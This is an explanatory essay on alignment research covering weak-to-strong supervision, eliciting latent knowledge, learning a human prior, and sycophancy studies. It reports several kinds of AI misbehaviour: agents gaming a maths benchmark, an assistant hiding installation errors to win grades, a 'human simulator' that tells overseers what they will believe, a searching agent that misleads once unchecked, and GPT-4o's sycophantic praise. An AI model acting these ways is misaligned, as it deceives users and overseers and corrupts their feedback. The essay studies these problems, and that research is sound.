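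With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, which makes sense because the loss helps a student keep an answer that disagrees with the label, whether or not that answer is right.

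The method looks weaker on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tried it with open models on two sets of preferences between chatbot replies. It improved accuracy for all six pairs of models on one set, by 0.04 to 1.7 percentage points, but lowered it for five of the six on the other.

### The strongest results since

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to get much better results on preference data. Two people first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested ideas in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor and the student were both small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

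One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, treats the supervisor's label as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, with the student's probability before any training as the prior. The method estimates how often the supervisor says "yes" when the true answer is yes and when it is no, and lets those rates vary with the question.

Suppose the student assigns "yes" a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and the supervisor says "yes". If the supervisor says "yes" 70% of the time when that is the correct answer and 40% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.75 and the posterior is 16%. If the supervisor is as reliable as the radon detector, the ratio is 19 and the posterior is 68%. The student then trains on the posterior instead of the supervisor's label.

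The method works only if the student's prior is informative. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way. On new subjects, the agents' best method worked for both maths and coding problems, while another worked for maths but failed on code.

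The agents also found ways to score well without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. On the maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often the right one. Wen and colleagues had kept the main contest to chat preferences because those were harder to game. The 0.97 result is impressive, but it comes from one dataset and one pair of small models, so it doesn't mean that the problem is 97% solved.

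A different approach is to discard the supervisor's less reliable answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its answers was right. They then trained the student only on the answers this network rated most likely to be right. The network had to learn from questions with known answers, but those questions could come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, they trained it on one multiple-choice exam and applied it to five others.

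In one of these tests a model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion. The average scores on the five exams were:

| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisor | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen supervisor answers | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the most trusted answers | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0% |

Training on the trusted answers worked as well as training on the correct ones. But the student was already so far ahead of its supervisor that it would have recovered 0.78 of the gap before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, the randomly chosen answers gave 87% of the improvement that correct answers did, and the trusted ones gave 101%. Across all their pairs of models, trusted answers gave 93 to 114% on general knowledge, 89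 to 92% on maths and 76 to 110% on chess.

The chess results help explain how students could do better with a weak supervisor than with the official solutions. On the puzzles the method selected, about 5% of the supervisor's moves differed from the official solution, and in those cases a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move as stronger. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves with the official ones, the largest student got slightly worse, falling from 44.1% to 43.6%. That was still much better than the 39.9% it reached with official solutions on ordinary puzzles, so most of the gain must have come from the choice of puzzles, which leaned towards easy ones. This is useful for training but doesn't show much about how a student should treat a supervisor's errors.

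The method also needs a supervisor whose activations researchers can read. A version for human supervisors would have to use other signs of reliability, such as how long someone took to answer.

### When disagreement is an improvement

When a student trained on a supervisor's answers still disagrees with them, the measured difference between the two is the misfit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. They measure both errors and misfit by squared distance. The student chooses, from a set of answers it is able to learn, the ones closest to the labels. If that set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, then

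student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose the task is to estimate the radon level, on some scale, in a basement and in a flat on the twentieth floor. The true levels are 3 and 0, but the supervisor labels both 2. The student learned in pretraining that flats that high have no radon, and it can only learn answers in which the second number is 0. The closest it can get to the supervisor's labels, (2, 2), is (2, 0). The supervisor's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, and the student's is 1. The misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's, is 4, so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

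Now suppose everything else is the same, but the flat does have radon, perhaps from the concrete, and the true levels are 2 and 2.

| | Truth is (3, 0) | Truth is (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 0 |
| Student's error | 1 | 4 |
| Misfit | 4 | 4 |

The same disagreement now only adds error. The theorem doesn't apply, because (2, 2) is not among the answers the student can learn. Someone who saw only the labels and the student's answers would see a misfit of 4 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. So disagreement with a supervisor counts as improvement only under an assumption about the student, here that it can learn the truth.

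The proof uses a triangle with corners at the truth, the labels and the student's answer. The set is convex, so the line from the student's answer to the truth lies inside it. If the angle at the student's answer were less than 90°, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the labels, but the student's answer is already the closest point in the set. So the angle is at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the supervisor's error, which is the squared length of the side opposite that angle, is at least the sum of the student's error and the misfit, which are the squared lengths of the other two sides.

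The student can also do worse than its supervisor if the set of answers it can learn isn't convex. If the truth is (3, 0), the labels are (2, 2), and the student can learn only (3, 0) or (1, 3), it will pick (1, 3) because that is nearer to the labels. Its squared error will then be 13, compared with the supervisor's 5. The set is convex when researchers freeze a network and train only its last, linear layer, but usually not when they train the whole model.

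Charikar and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The gain was close to the misfit in both. On one molecular dataset, the students had an error of 1.07, above the formula's maximum of 0.90, because they couldn't represent the truth exactly. Using the formula to choose among eight students still identified the best one.

They then swapped the roles and gave the supervisor the better internal representation of the data. The students' loss in accuracy was about equal to their disagreement with the supervisor. The same thing happened when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the smaller network learned a better representation than the larger one. A large student that disagreed with a small supervisor was then usually wrong. A student's larger size alone therefore does not justify its disagreement.

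Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, where the answers are probabilities. This version requires an unusual training objective, which penalizes the student most for giving a high probability to an answer its supervisor rates unlikely, whereas standard training penalizes it most for giving a low probability to an answer its supervisor rates likely. The student must still be able to learn the truth.

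Xu and colleagues drop that condition, and convexity as well, but the bound then has an extra term, ε:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

The student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor only if ε is smaller than the misfit. In the radon example, if the supervisor would always give the same labels, the formula makes ε equal to 4 when the truth is (3, 0). That equals the misfit, so the student is guaranteed only to do no worse than its supervisor. When the truth is (2, 2), ε is 8 and the bound on the student's error is 4, which is exactly the error it has. The guarantee holds only under an assumption about the student.

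The extra term vanishes if the student's answers equal the average answer of all the supervisors that might have trained it. Suppose the level in a basement is 3, and half of the possible supervisors would say 1 and half would say 3. Their average squared error is 2. A student that answers 2 whichever supervisor trained it has a squared error of 1. It avoids the error that comes from differences between supervisors, but keeps the error in their average, which is too low. Xu and colleagues found in experiments that students trained on the averaged answers of several supervisors did better than students trained on one.

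If some people mislabel a photo because they are tired, the errors will mostly average out, but no amount of averaging will remove errors caused by a false belief that nearly everyone holds. Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, for a simplified model of how language models represent concepts, that training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the truth, even if the labels are refined first.

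### A student that reports what its supervisor would believe

A student that reproduces its labels exactly has no misfit and gains nothing, even if it has the knowledge to do better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the vault includes the theft, but the people see a diamond. They ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

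They want a direct reporter, which would answer from the AI's own model of the vault and say no. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which would work out what the people would conclude from the camera picture and say yes. A human simulator may need the AI's full knowledge of the vault to predict what the camera will show, but it uses that knowledge only to predict people's beliefs.

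Suppose people label 1,000 such questions and the camera fools them on 20. A human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, and a direct reporter matches 980. Training on the labels therefore favours the simulator, because the direct reporter's true answers to the other 20 questions count as mistakes. If the developers could find and remove those 20 questions, both would match all the remaining labels, and the data would favour neither. The result of training would then depend on which was easier to learn.

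Developers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. That would rule out a simulator of people who know only what the camera shows, but not a simulator of the developers, who would still fall for a trick they hadn't thought of. The confidence loss doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the student more confident in whatever it currently answers, even if those answers are predictions of its supervisor's beliefs.

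There is no proof that training will produce a human simulator. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which is some evidence against it. But they think their set-up makes imitation look harder than it will be. Their students hadn't been pretrained to imitate small language models, but a model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say. Such a model may find it easier to learn to predict its human supervisors' answers than to report what it knows.

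"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that some of the tasks had probably appeared in the student models' pretraining data, perhaps with good human answers. Knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to bring out. In one test of this, a strong image model that had learned from pictures without labels did much better than the older, weaker model that supervised it. That is encouraging, but people could still check the right answers in that test.

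### Graders who see only part of the outcome

If graders see only part of what a system did, it can also learn to make its work look good without modelling anybody's beliefs. Suppose an AI assistant installs software, and a user who sees only the log gives the assistant a score of 1 if she thinks the installation worked and 0 if she thinks it failed. The assistant can use one of three methods.

| Method | Works | Average grade |
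| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick installation, errors shown | 60% | 0.6 |
| Quick installation, errors hidden | 60% | 1.0 |
| Careful installation that prints alarming warnings | 80% | 0.5 |

Hiding the errors leaves a clean log every time, and the supervisor takes a clean log to mean success. The careful method works most often, but its warnings make her think it failed half the time. Each of her grades is reasonable given the log she saw, but training on them will push the assistant towards hiding errors and away from the careful method, which serves her best.

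In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues proved that when graders see only part of the outcome, training on their feedback can produce a system that makes its work look better than it is, sacrifices some quality to make good work more visible, or does both. The system doesn't need to intend this, because the training reinforces whatever earned high grades.

The incentive in the example depends on the user's false belief about the assistant. If she knew that it hid errors, she would learn nothing from a clean log and would give it 0.6, the same as when the assistant shows errors. She could also ask for the full log. Neither remedy works well when nobody knows what the system has learned to hide, or when the full log is a million lines long. Paul Christiano has proposed aiming instead for the answers people would give if they could take in all of the data.

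## Learning the prior: reaching the beliefs a user would reach with more data

An AI that has read millions of radon records will reach conclusions its user hasn't, and she may find some of them hard to believe. There are too many records for her to read and check. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a way to get the conclusions she would have reached if she had started from her own prior and learned from all the records. If an AI's belief meets that standard, she disagrees with it only because she hasn't seen the evidence. Training a neural network on the records won't reliably produce such beliefs, because the network doesn't start from her prior.

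### The prior of a neural network

Many different rules can fit the same data, and training a network picks one of them. Beth Barnes, who worked on the proposal with Christiano at OpenAI, uses the example of dog photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. These photographs fit both the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf and the rule that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. A person would find the second rule absurd, even if she had never seen a husky. A network might well learn it and then fail to recognize a husky standing on grass.

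Whatever makes a network favour one rule over another works as its prior. Christiano describes this prior as an accident of the training method, which may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one the optimiser finds most easily, or the one that still works when parts of it are randomly switched off. None of these preferences leads to beliefs close to those a person would form from the same data.

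Christiano thinks this is a safety problem as well as a waste of data. He argues from universal priors, which give some probability to every pattern a computer could produce. The standard universal prior treats the world as the output of a randomly chosen program, so shorter programs are more likely. With enough data, the choice of programming language stops mattering, but with limited data it can matter a lot. Suppose a clumsy language requires every character to be typed ten times. A program that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language then takes 10,000 in the clumsy one. But if a translator for the sensible language is only 100 characters long, it takes 1,000 characters in the clumsy language, and the program can then follow in its original 1,000. The shortest explanation of the data is therefore 2,000 characters long, and it begins by replacing the prior with a better one.

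An intelligent agent could also serve as a better prior, because it can work out which explanations make sense. So Christiano expects that a search for good predictors may find an agent that predicts well for reasons of its own and may stop doing so once nobody can check its predictions. The search may also find a model that tells people what they would find convincing, like the human simulator in the vault example. He proposes giving the system a good enough prior at the start that such an agent would have no advantage.

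The argument about agents is speculative and disputed. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why its author used to doubt it. A universal prior weighs evidence properly, so if it takes seriously the idea that it is in a simulation whose owners will interfere with it, perhaps people should too, and its belief is not the result of an attack. The author has since been "somewhat" persuaded by the argument. The husky on the grass is a problem whether or not the argument is right.

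### Searching for a text

Suppose the records form a dataset D that pairs each question x with its correct answer y, and the AI has to answer a new set of questions, D*. If D were small, a person could read it, learn from it, and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A network trained to imitate her answers could then answer the rest. This fails when D has billions of records, because no person could read them all.

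Christiano's solution is to search for a text, Z, that tells her what she would have learned from D. It might contain a few models, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The best text, Z*, is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

The sum runs over all the records in D. Prior(Z) is how probable she thinks the text is before she sees any data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability she would give to answer y if she took the text as true. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the formula is Bayes' rule without the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. She only has to judge one text or one record at a time, but this assumes that, once she accepts Z, seeing one record would not change the probabilities she gives for another.

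She couldn't make the billions of simple judgements this requires, so networks learn to imitate her. One predicts how plausible she would find a text, perhaps after training on many cases in which she chose the more plausible of two. Another predicts what answer to a question she would expect if a text were true. A computer uses both to search for Z*. People then read Z* and answer a sample of the questions in D*, and a final network learns from those answers to answer the rest.

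Unlike training on a weak supervisor's answers, this imitation doesn't make her errors the target. The networks learn what she would conclude from a text, while the search scores the text against the correct answers in D. If she believes something false that D contradicts, the search will favour a text that corrects her. Each network works only on questions from the same pool as its training questions. People extend a rule from snow to grass when they apply Z*, so nobody has to trust a network to do that.

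Barnes calls a simplified version of the scheme imitative generalization. In the dog example, Z is a string of instructions such as "A greyhound is a tall, very skinny dog." People who don't know the breeds judge how plausible the instructions are and use them to label photographs. The white-pixel rule fits the training photographs as well as the sensible rule does, but the search should reject it because people find it so unlikely. People could then use the chosen instructions to recognise a husky on grass.

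In imitative generalization, an explanation scores well only if people who rely on it get the answers right. It would be simpler to have the AI predict the answers and explain them, and to penalize it when an explanation sounds suspicious, but the explanation might have nothing to do with how the AI got its answers.

### When her own prior tells her to change her mind

Suppose the woman with the basement wonders why some houses have more radon than the house next door. Theory A says it is chance. Theory B is a page of rules about soil and foundations that picks out the likelier house in each pair. She gives A a probability of 0.70 and B only 0.05, and divides the rest among other theories, which do badly. The AI has records for 20 pairs of houses that she has never seen. Theory A gives each record a probability of 0.5, and theory B gives each 0.6. (For B this is a simplification, but rules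 that were 80% confident about every pair and right about 16 of the 20 would do about as well.)

| | Theory A | Theory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of her prior | −0.36 | −3.00 |
| Logarithm of the probability of the 20 records | −13.86 | −10.22 |
| Total | −14.22 | −13.21 |

B has the higher total. Each record is 1.2 times as likely under B as under A (0.6/0.5), so the 20 records together favour B by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38. She began by thinking A 14 times as likely as B, so B is now about 2.7 times as likely as A. B overtook A at the fifteenth record.

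So the AI believes a theory that she would have rejected at the start, and her own prior, combined with the records, requires that belief. The AI doesn't need to ask her to defer to it, because it used only the records and her opinion of the two theories. She could object that someone made up the records, or that the rules don't give those probabilities, but she can't say that the AI substituted its judgement for hers.

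Her prior still counts against theories that fit the data well but make no sense. Suppose a third theory says that radon depends in some complicated way on the house number. It gives each record a probability of 0.9, but she initially thinks it has one chance in a billion of being true. After 20 records, she still considers B about 15,000 times as probable, whereas a learner that saw nothing odd about house numbers would already have chosen the third theory. She would prefer it to B only after 44 records that fit equally well, and she should probably then investigate whether house numbers matter.

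She should still not treat B as certain. If only A and B are left, she should be 73% sure of B and give a probability of about 57%, not 60%, to the house B picks from the next pair. Christiano wanted Z to be able to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for a quantity. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a write-up from a training programme for safety researchers, points out that the scheme as usually written finds only the most probable text. That could mislead her, because B leads A by only 2.7 to 1.

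### Whether she could judge the text

A few pages can't hold everything that a network learns from billions of records. Christiano therefore suggested that Z could be a library that nobody would read in full. To answer a question, two AI systems would debate what follows if everything in the library is true, and a person would judge the debate from the short passages they cited. This seems workable for prediction, since only a few passages matter to any one question, but the judge must also estimate how probable the entire library is.

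*Notes on Learning the Prior*, which builds on work by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, explains why it is hard for a user to judge how likely a long text is to be true. If a text makes 1,000 unrelated claims and she is 99.9% sure of each, she should be only 37% sure that they are all true. The claims in a real text are related, so how sure she should be of the whole text depends on exactly how they are related.

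The probabilities of small groups of claims don't determine how likely all the claims are to be true together. For example, three claims about a roll of a four-sided die could be that it shows 1 or 2, that it shows 1 or 3, and that it shows 1 or 4. Each is 50% likely, any two are both true 25% of the time, and all three are true 25% of the time, when the die shows 1. If the last claim is replaced with "it shows 2 or 3", the probabilities of single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. Someone arguing for a text that makes these three claims could cite only the pairs and make the text look 25% likely, when it is impossible. Irving hopes that judgements about small groups of claims will usually come close enough, but researchers would first have to learn how these judgements fail, in order to know how much margin to leave.

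Z could instead be a neural network whose parts have labels, such as "pointed ears". The search would look for weights and labels that people find plausible together and that help them answer correctly. If the part labelled "pointed ears" detects boats, people who rely on it will misidentify dogs. But labelling a snow detector "husky" would cause no errors on the training photographs, so only the reader's prior can exclude it. She would have to notice that the network looks at neither ears nor fur.

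In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes described another way to cheat. A text that says "copy the output of this big neural network" would get all the training answers right but leave the reader still trusting a network she doesn't understand. Her prior would have to penalize that text so heavily that any text explaining more of what the network had learned would beat it. Barnes thought this might be possible but found it confusing, and she said there was no reasonable version of the scheme yet. It is hard to see, for instance, how anyone would write down what AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has learned in a form that a person could follow.

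By 2021, Christiano had moved away from the library. In a comment on his original post, he wrote that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces, and that this might just restate the original problem. Irving also expects Z to end up as a network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that, in that case, the scheme may reduce to a proposal by Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of networks, to examine a trained network and have people use what it has learned without running it.

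Someone, or something, might also choose a text to mislead. A commenter on Christiano's post asked how anyone could know that a search starting from an untrustworthy prior would produce a safe one. If the network doing the search had dangerous aims, it would have reason to choose a text that looked sensible, predicted the records well and went wrong only where nobody could check. The formula's only protection against this is the reader's sense of what is plausible, and a capable enough writer could probably get around that.

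### Imitated judgements

The human judgements in the scheme mostly come from networks trained to imitate people. Another commenter on *Learning the prior*, ESRogs, asked whether this brought back the same problem, since the imitators have strange priors too. Christiano replied that people can answer as many questions from D* as the developers like. The imitator then faces questions of the kind it trained on, where networks do well.

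Daniel Kokotajlo objected that an imitator could still behave dangerously on rare occasions. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions for training and the network then answers 10,000 more. If each of the network's answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, there is about a 10% chance that a catastrophic answer appears in the first 1,000 questions and about a 63% chance that one appears in the next 10,000. Hubinger agreed. Christiano accepted that the method guarantees only good average answers and that rare failures need another remedy, but said that without the scheme developers wouldn't know which answers were good. That seems a fair defence of a proposal about what to train towards, but safety would still depend heavily on the other remedy.

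Christiano also wrote that the generalization "is now coming entirely from human beliefs", which was too strong. Two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human answers, will give slightly different answers to new questions, and the people can't be the source of the difference. He explained that he meant the step from D to D*, which people do make. He also expects an image classifier built this way to be as easy to fool with doctored pictures as existing ones. And a network that gives the answers a person would give might do so only as a means to something else. This danger was part of the motivation for the scheme, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds no strong argument that the scheme prevents it.

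### Whose prior

People are bad at judging how likely unfamiliar claims are, and some critics say this is the main reason we need science. Defenders of the scheme reply that science mostly works by collecting data, which the scheme also does, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data. They also say that if people, with all the help AI can give them, decide that a network's prior is better than theirs, they can adopt it. This seems right, but it assumes that people can recognise a better prior.

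People's priors may at least be measurable. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a program that works like a very small version of Christiano's scheme, though not to test it. In one task, people see numbers such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge how likely other numbers are to belong with them. A language model proposes up to 100 descriptions in English, such as "powers of two" or "even numbers". The program turns each description into code to find which numbers it covers, then weighs it by a prior and by how well it explains the examples.

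Among descriptions that fit the examples, those covering fewer numbers get more support. Of the numbers up to 100, 7 are powers of two and 50 are even, so seeing 16 favours powers of two by 50 to 7. Seeing all four numbers favours powers of two by about 2,600 to 1, ignoring a small allowance for noise.

Ellis fitted the prior to the average judgements of eight people, and the program then closely predicted their judgements on test numbers not used in the fitting. GPT-4, asked directly, gave very different judgements, though they weren't wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. Fitting the prior to people's judgements also made the program more accurate on average at learning concepts, so human priors are at least somewhat useful. But these tasks are much easier than estimating the probability of a library, because people could do them unaided and code, not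 a person, determined what each description implied.

An average of eight people's priors also isn't any one person's prior. Suppose the woman's neighbour agrees with her about theory A but gives theory B one chance in 10,000. After the same 20 records, the neighbour should still favour A by about 180 to 1, and she would need 49 records to change her mind. If she gives B no chance, no number of records will be enough. Given the same evidence, an AI that worked from each user's prior would tell one of them that soil and foundations matter and the other that it is chance.

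People who think rational agents must share a common prior would say that at least one of the two women started with the wrong one. Barnes told AXRP that she wasn't sure people would agree even on how to improve their views about ethics. Some might say the right way to begin is to lock in one's faith and not let arguments corrupt it. But both neighbours can accept that the 20 records favour B by 38 to 1, because that ratio doesn't depend on their priors. An AI could give them both the ratio and tell each what it implies given her prior.

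## Sycophancy: models that give up correct answers when the user disagrees

If an AI tells two neighbours what the same radon records imply for each of them, at least one may dislike the answer. The AI could please both by telling each that she was right all along, but this would be sycophancy, which is agreement beyond what the evidence justifies. Each neighbour would learn almost nothing from the AI's agreement, since it would have agreed with the other too.

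### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes a user who said the chatbot had praised their decision to stop taking medication. It also praised another user who said they had steered a trolley into several animals to save a toaster. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes someone who wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These accounts come from users, and OpenAI declined to comment on the first. However, it accepted that the update was overly flattering and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

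OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses on several reward signals, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal rewarded responses that users liked, and users who have a fact wrong will often like a reply that agrees with them.

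Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users. But users in a small trial preferred it and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the trial. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because it restored a March version that chief executive Sam Altman had apparently also called sycophantic.

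### How much a user's word should count

GPT-4o's users complained mostly about its praise, and it is hard to say how much praise a business idea deserves. It is easier to say how far a model should move toward a user's opinion on a factual question. Users know things that models don't, so their opinions are evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to weigh an opinion once we know how often the person is right.

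Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The model gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.02, and each of the other eight 0.01. The user says the answer is B. She is right on 60% of such questions, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong answers. If B is correct, she has a 60% chance of saying B. If A is correct, the chance is 40% divided by nine, or 4.4%. Her answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 13.5 in favor of B over A. A started out 45 times as likely as B, so it is still 3.3 times as likely after her answer. The model should become less sure of A but should still answer A.

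| How often she is right | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of A afterwards | Probability of B afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.25 | 88% | 4% |
| 60% | 13.5 | 72% | 22% |
| 83% | 45 | 48% | 48% |
| 90% | 81 | 35% | 62% |

The break-even point is 83%. If a user is right more often than that, the model should change its answer to B, even if B later turns out to be wrong, because the model could use only the evidence it had. By the same reasoning, a model that switches to B for a user who is right 60% of the time is sycophantic even if B is correct.

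Assuming that her errors spread evenly usually overstates the strength of her opinion as evidence, because people tend to make the same plausible mistakes. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, but when the answer to a question like this one is A, half of her errors are B. The likelihood ratio favoring B falls from 81 to 18, and A remains 2.5 times as likely as B.

Whether the user has said anything new also matters. Suppose the user who is right 60% of the time repeats that the answer is B after hearing the model's answer. If the model treated this as a second independent opinion, the likelihood ratio would be 13.5 × 13.5, or 182, and B would lead by 4 to 1. But she has the same evidence as before. Her persistence is slight evidence for B, since she might have given way if she had been guessing, but it warrants far less than another factor of 13.5. The model would do better to ask why she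 thinks so, because it can check a reason directly but rarely knows how often she is right.

### What makes models change their answers

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether the user has any special power to change a model's answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. To each question that a model answered correctly on its own, they then added a sentence backing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

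The sentence might attribute the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool, and each of these changed some answers. The user had more influence than a third party with no credentials, but far less than an apparently credible source. A lookup tool's result was especially influential, and for most models it had nearly as much influence when a user merely reported it.

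Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Bayes' rule requires a shift in that direction, but the result doesn't show that the models shifted by the right amount.

In another test, the user and an outside source each gave a different wrong answer in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they usually adopted the answer of whichever one the prompt presented as more trustworthy, and this preference was often large. A tendency to agree with the user would not by itself explain this pattern.

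To test whether models agree with users because the users will read the reply, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would ever see it. In both cases they said that only correctness counted towards the score. The user's false claim changed answers by about the same amount either way. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could use that information when it mattered. This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It is weaker evidence about how they came to behave this way, because a habit rewarded in training can persist after the reward is gone.

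### A model that is hard to move

A model that ignored everything but the question would get a perfect score on a test that counted only how often users talked it out of correct answers, but it would never learn from a user who was right. So Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, this time with the user or a credible source backing the correct answer.

With these questions making up half of the total, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source took the position instead, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it mostly kept its original answer whoever disagreed, even when the correction was right. Sonnet 5 accepted almost anything from a credible source, even when the source was wrong. Sonnet 5 was still better at telling good evidence from a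 bare opinion, since a credible source raised its rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

Opus 5 may be harder for anyone to sway because it is more confident in its answers. To control for this, the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling it not to defer too readily to the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but they also made the models less willing to follow credible ones. Across the frontier models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in deference to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they always moved in proportion. That figure comes from only four models and two prompts, but the correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, for which the researchers also tried altering internal activations.

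They then looked inside those two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to an unsupported user, and estimated how much each of its weights contributed. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the remaining billions to zero. On new questions with the same wording, the share on which Llama gave in fell from 57% to 38%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. The models' scores on most tests of reading, knowledge and coding barely changed.

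The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although none of the 512 cases involved an outside source. Shapira and colleagues measured this by the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a model gives an answer. When a reliable source backed the correct answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the log odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the change to the model and by only 2.86 after it. When a user backed a wrong answer, the increase fell from 5.59 to 3.63. So Llama lost more than half of its response to good corrections and only about a third of its response to bad suggestions. Qwen did better, losing a quarter of its response to good corrections and two fifths of its response to bad suggestions.

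The figure of 5.59 also shows how much weight Llama gave a user's opinion in the first place. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an opinion stated without argument multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 270. On questions with four or five options, an increase that large would be justified if the user were correct about 99% of the time.

The researchers also chose another set of 1,000 weights using only cases in which models followed reliable sources. About a third of these matched the weights they had chosen for sycophancy, compared with 1% of the weights chosen for recalling facts and 70 to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy search with new examples. Sycophancy and following reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other. These models are too small to support many conclusions about Opus 5.

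Removing the weights did not consistently reduce flattery. The altered Llama was less positive about users' poems but more positive about their mathematics. A change that stops models from abandoning correct answers may therefore not reduce the excessive praise that embarrassed OpenAI.

### Measuring the extra weight given to users

*BASIL* measures sycophancy through the probabilities that models state, so it can cover questions with no agreed answer. Models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each model gave a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to a named third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user.

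BASIL's descriptive measure is the change in log odds between two of these conditions. The change from no opinion to a third party's opinion shows how much the model responds to anyone's view. BASIL treats the further change when the view is the user's as sycophantic.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
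| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

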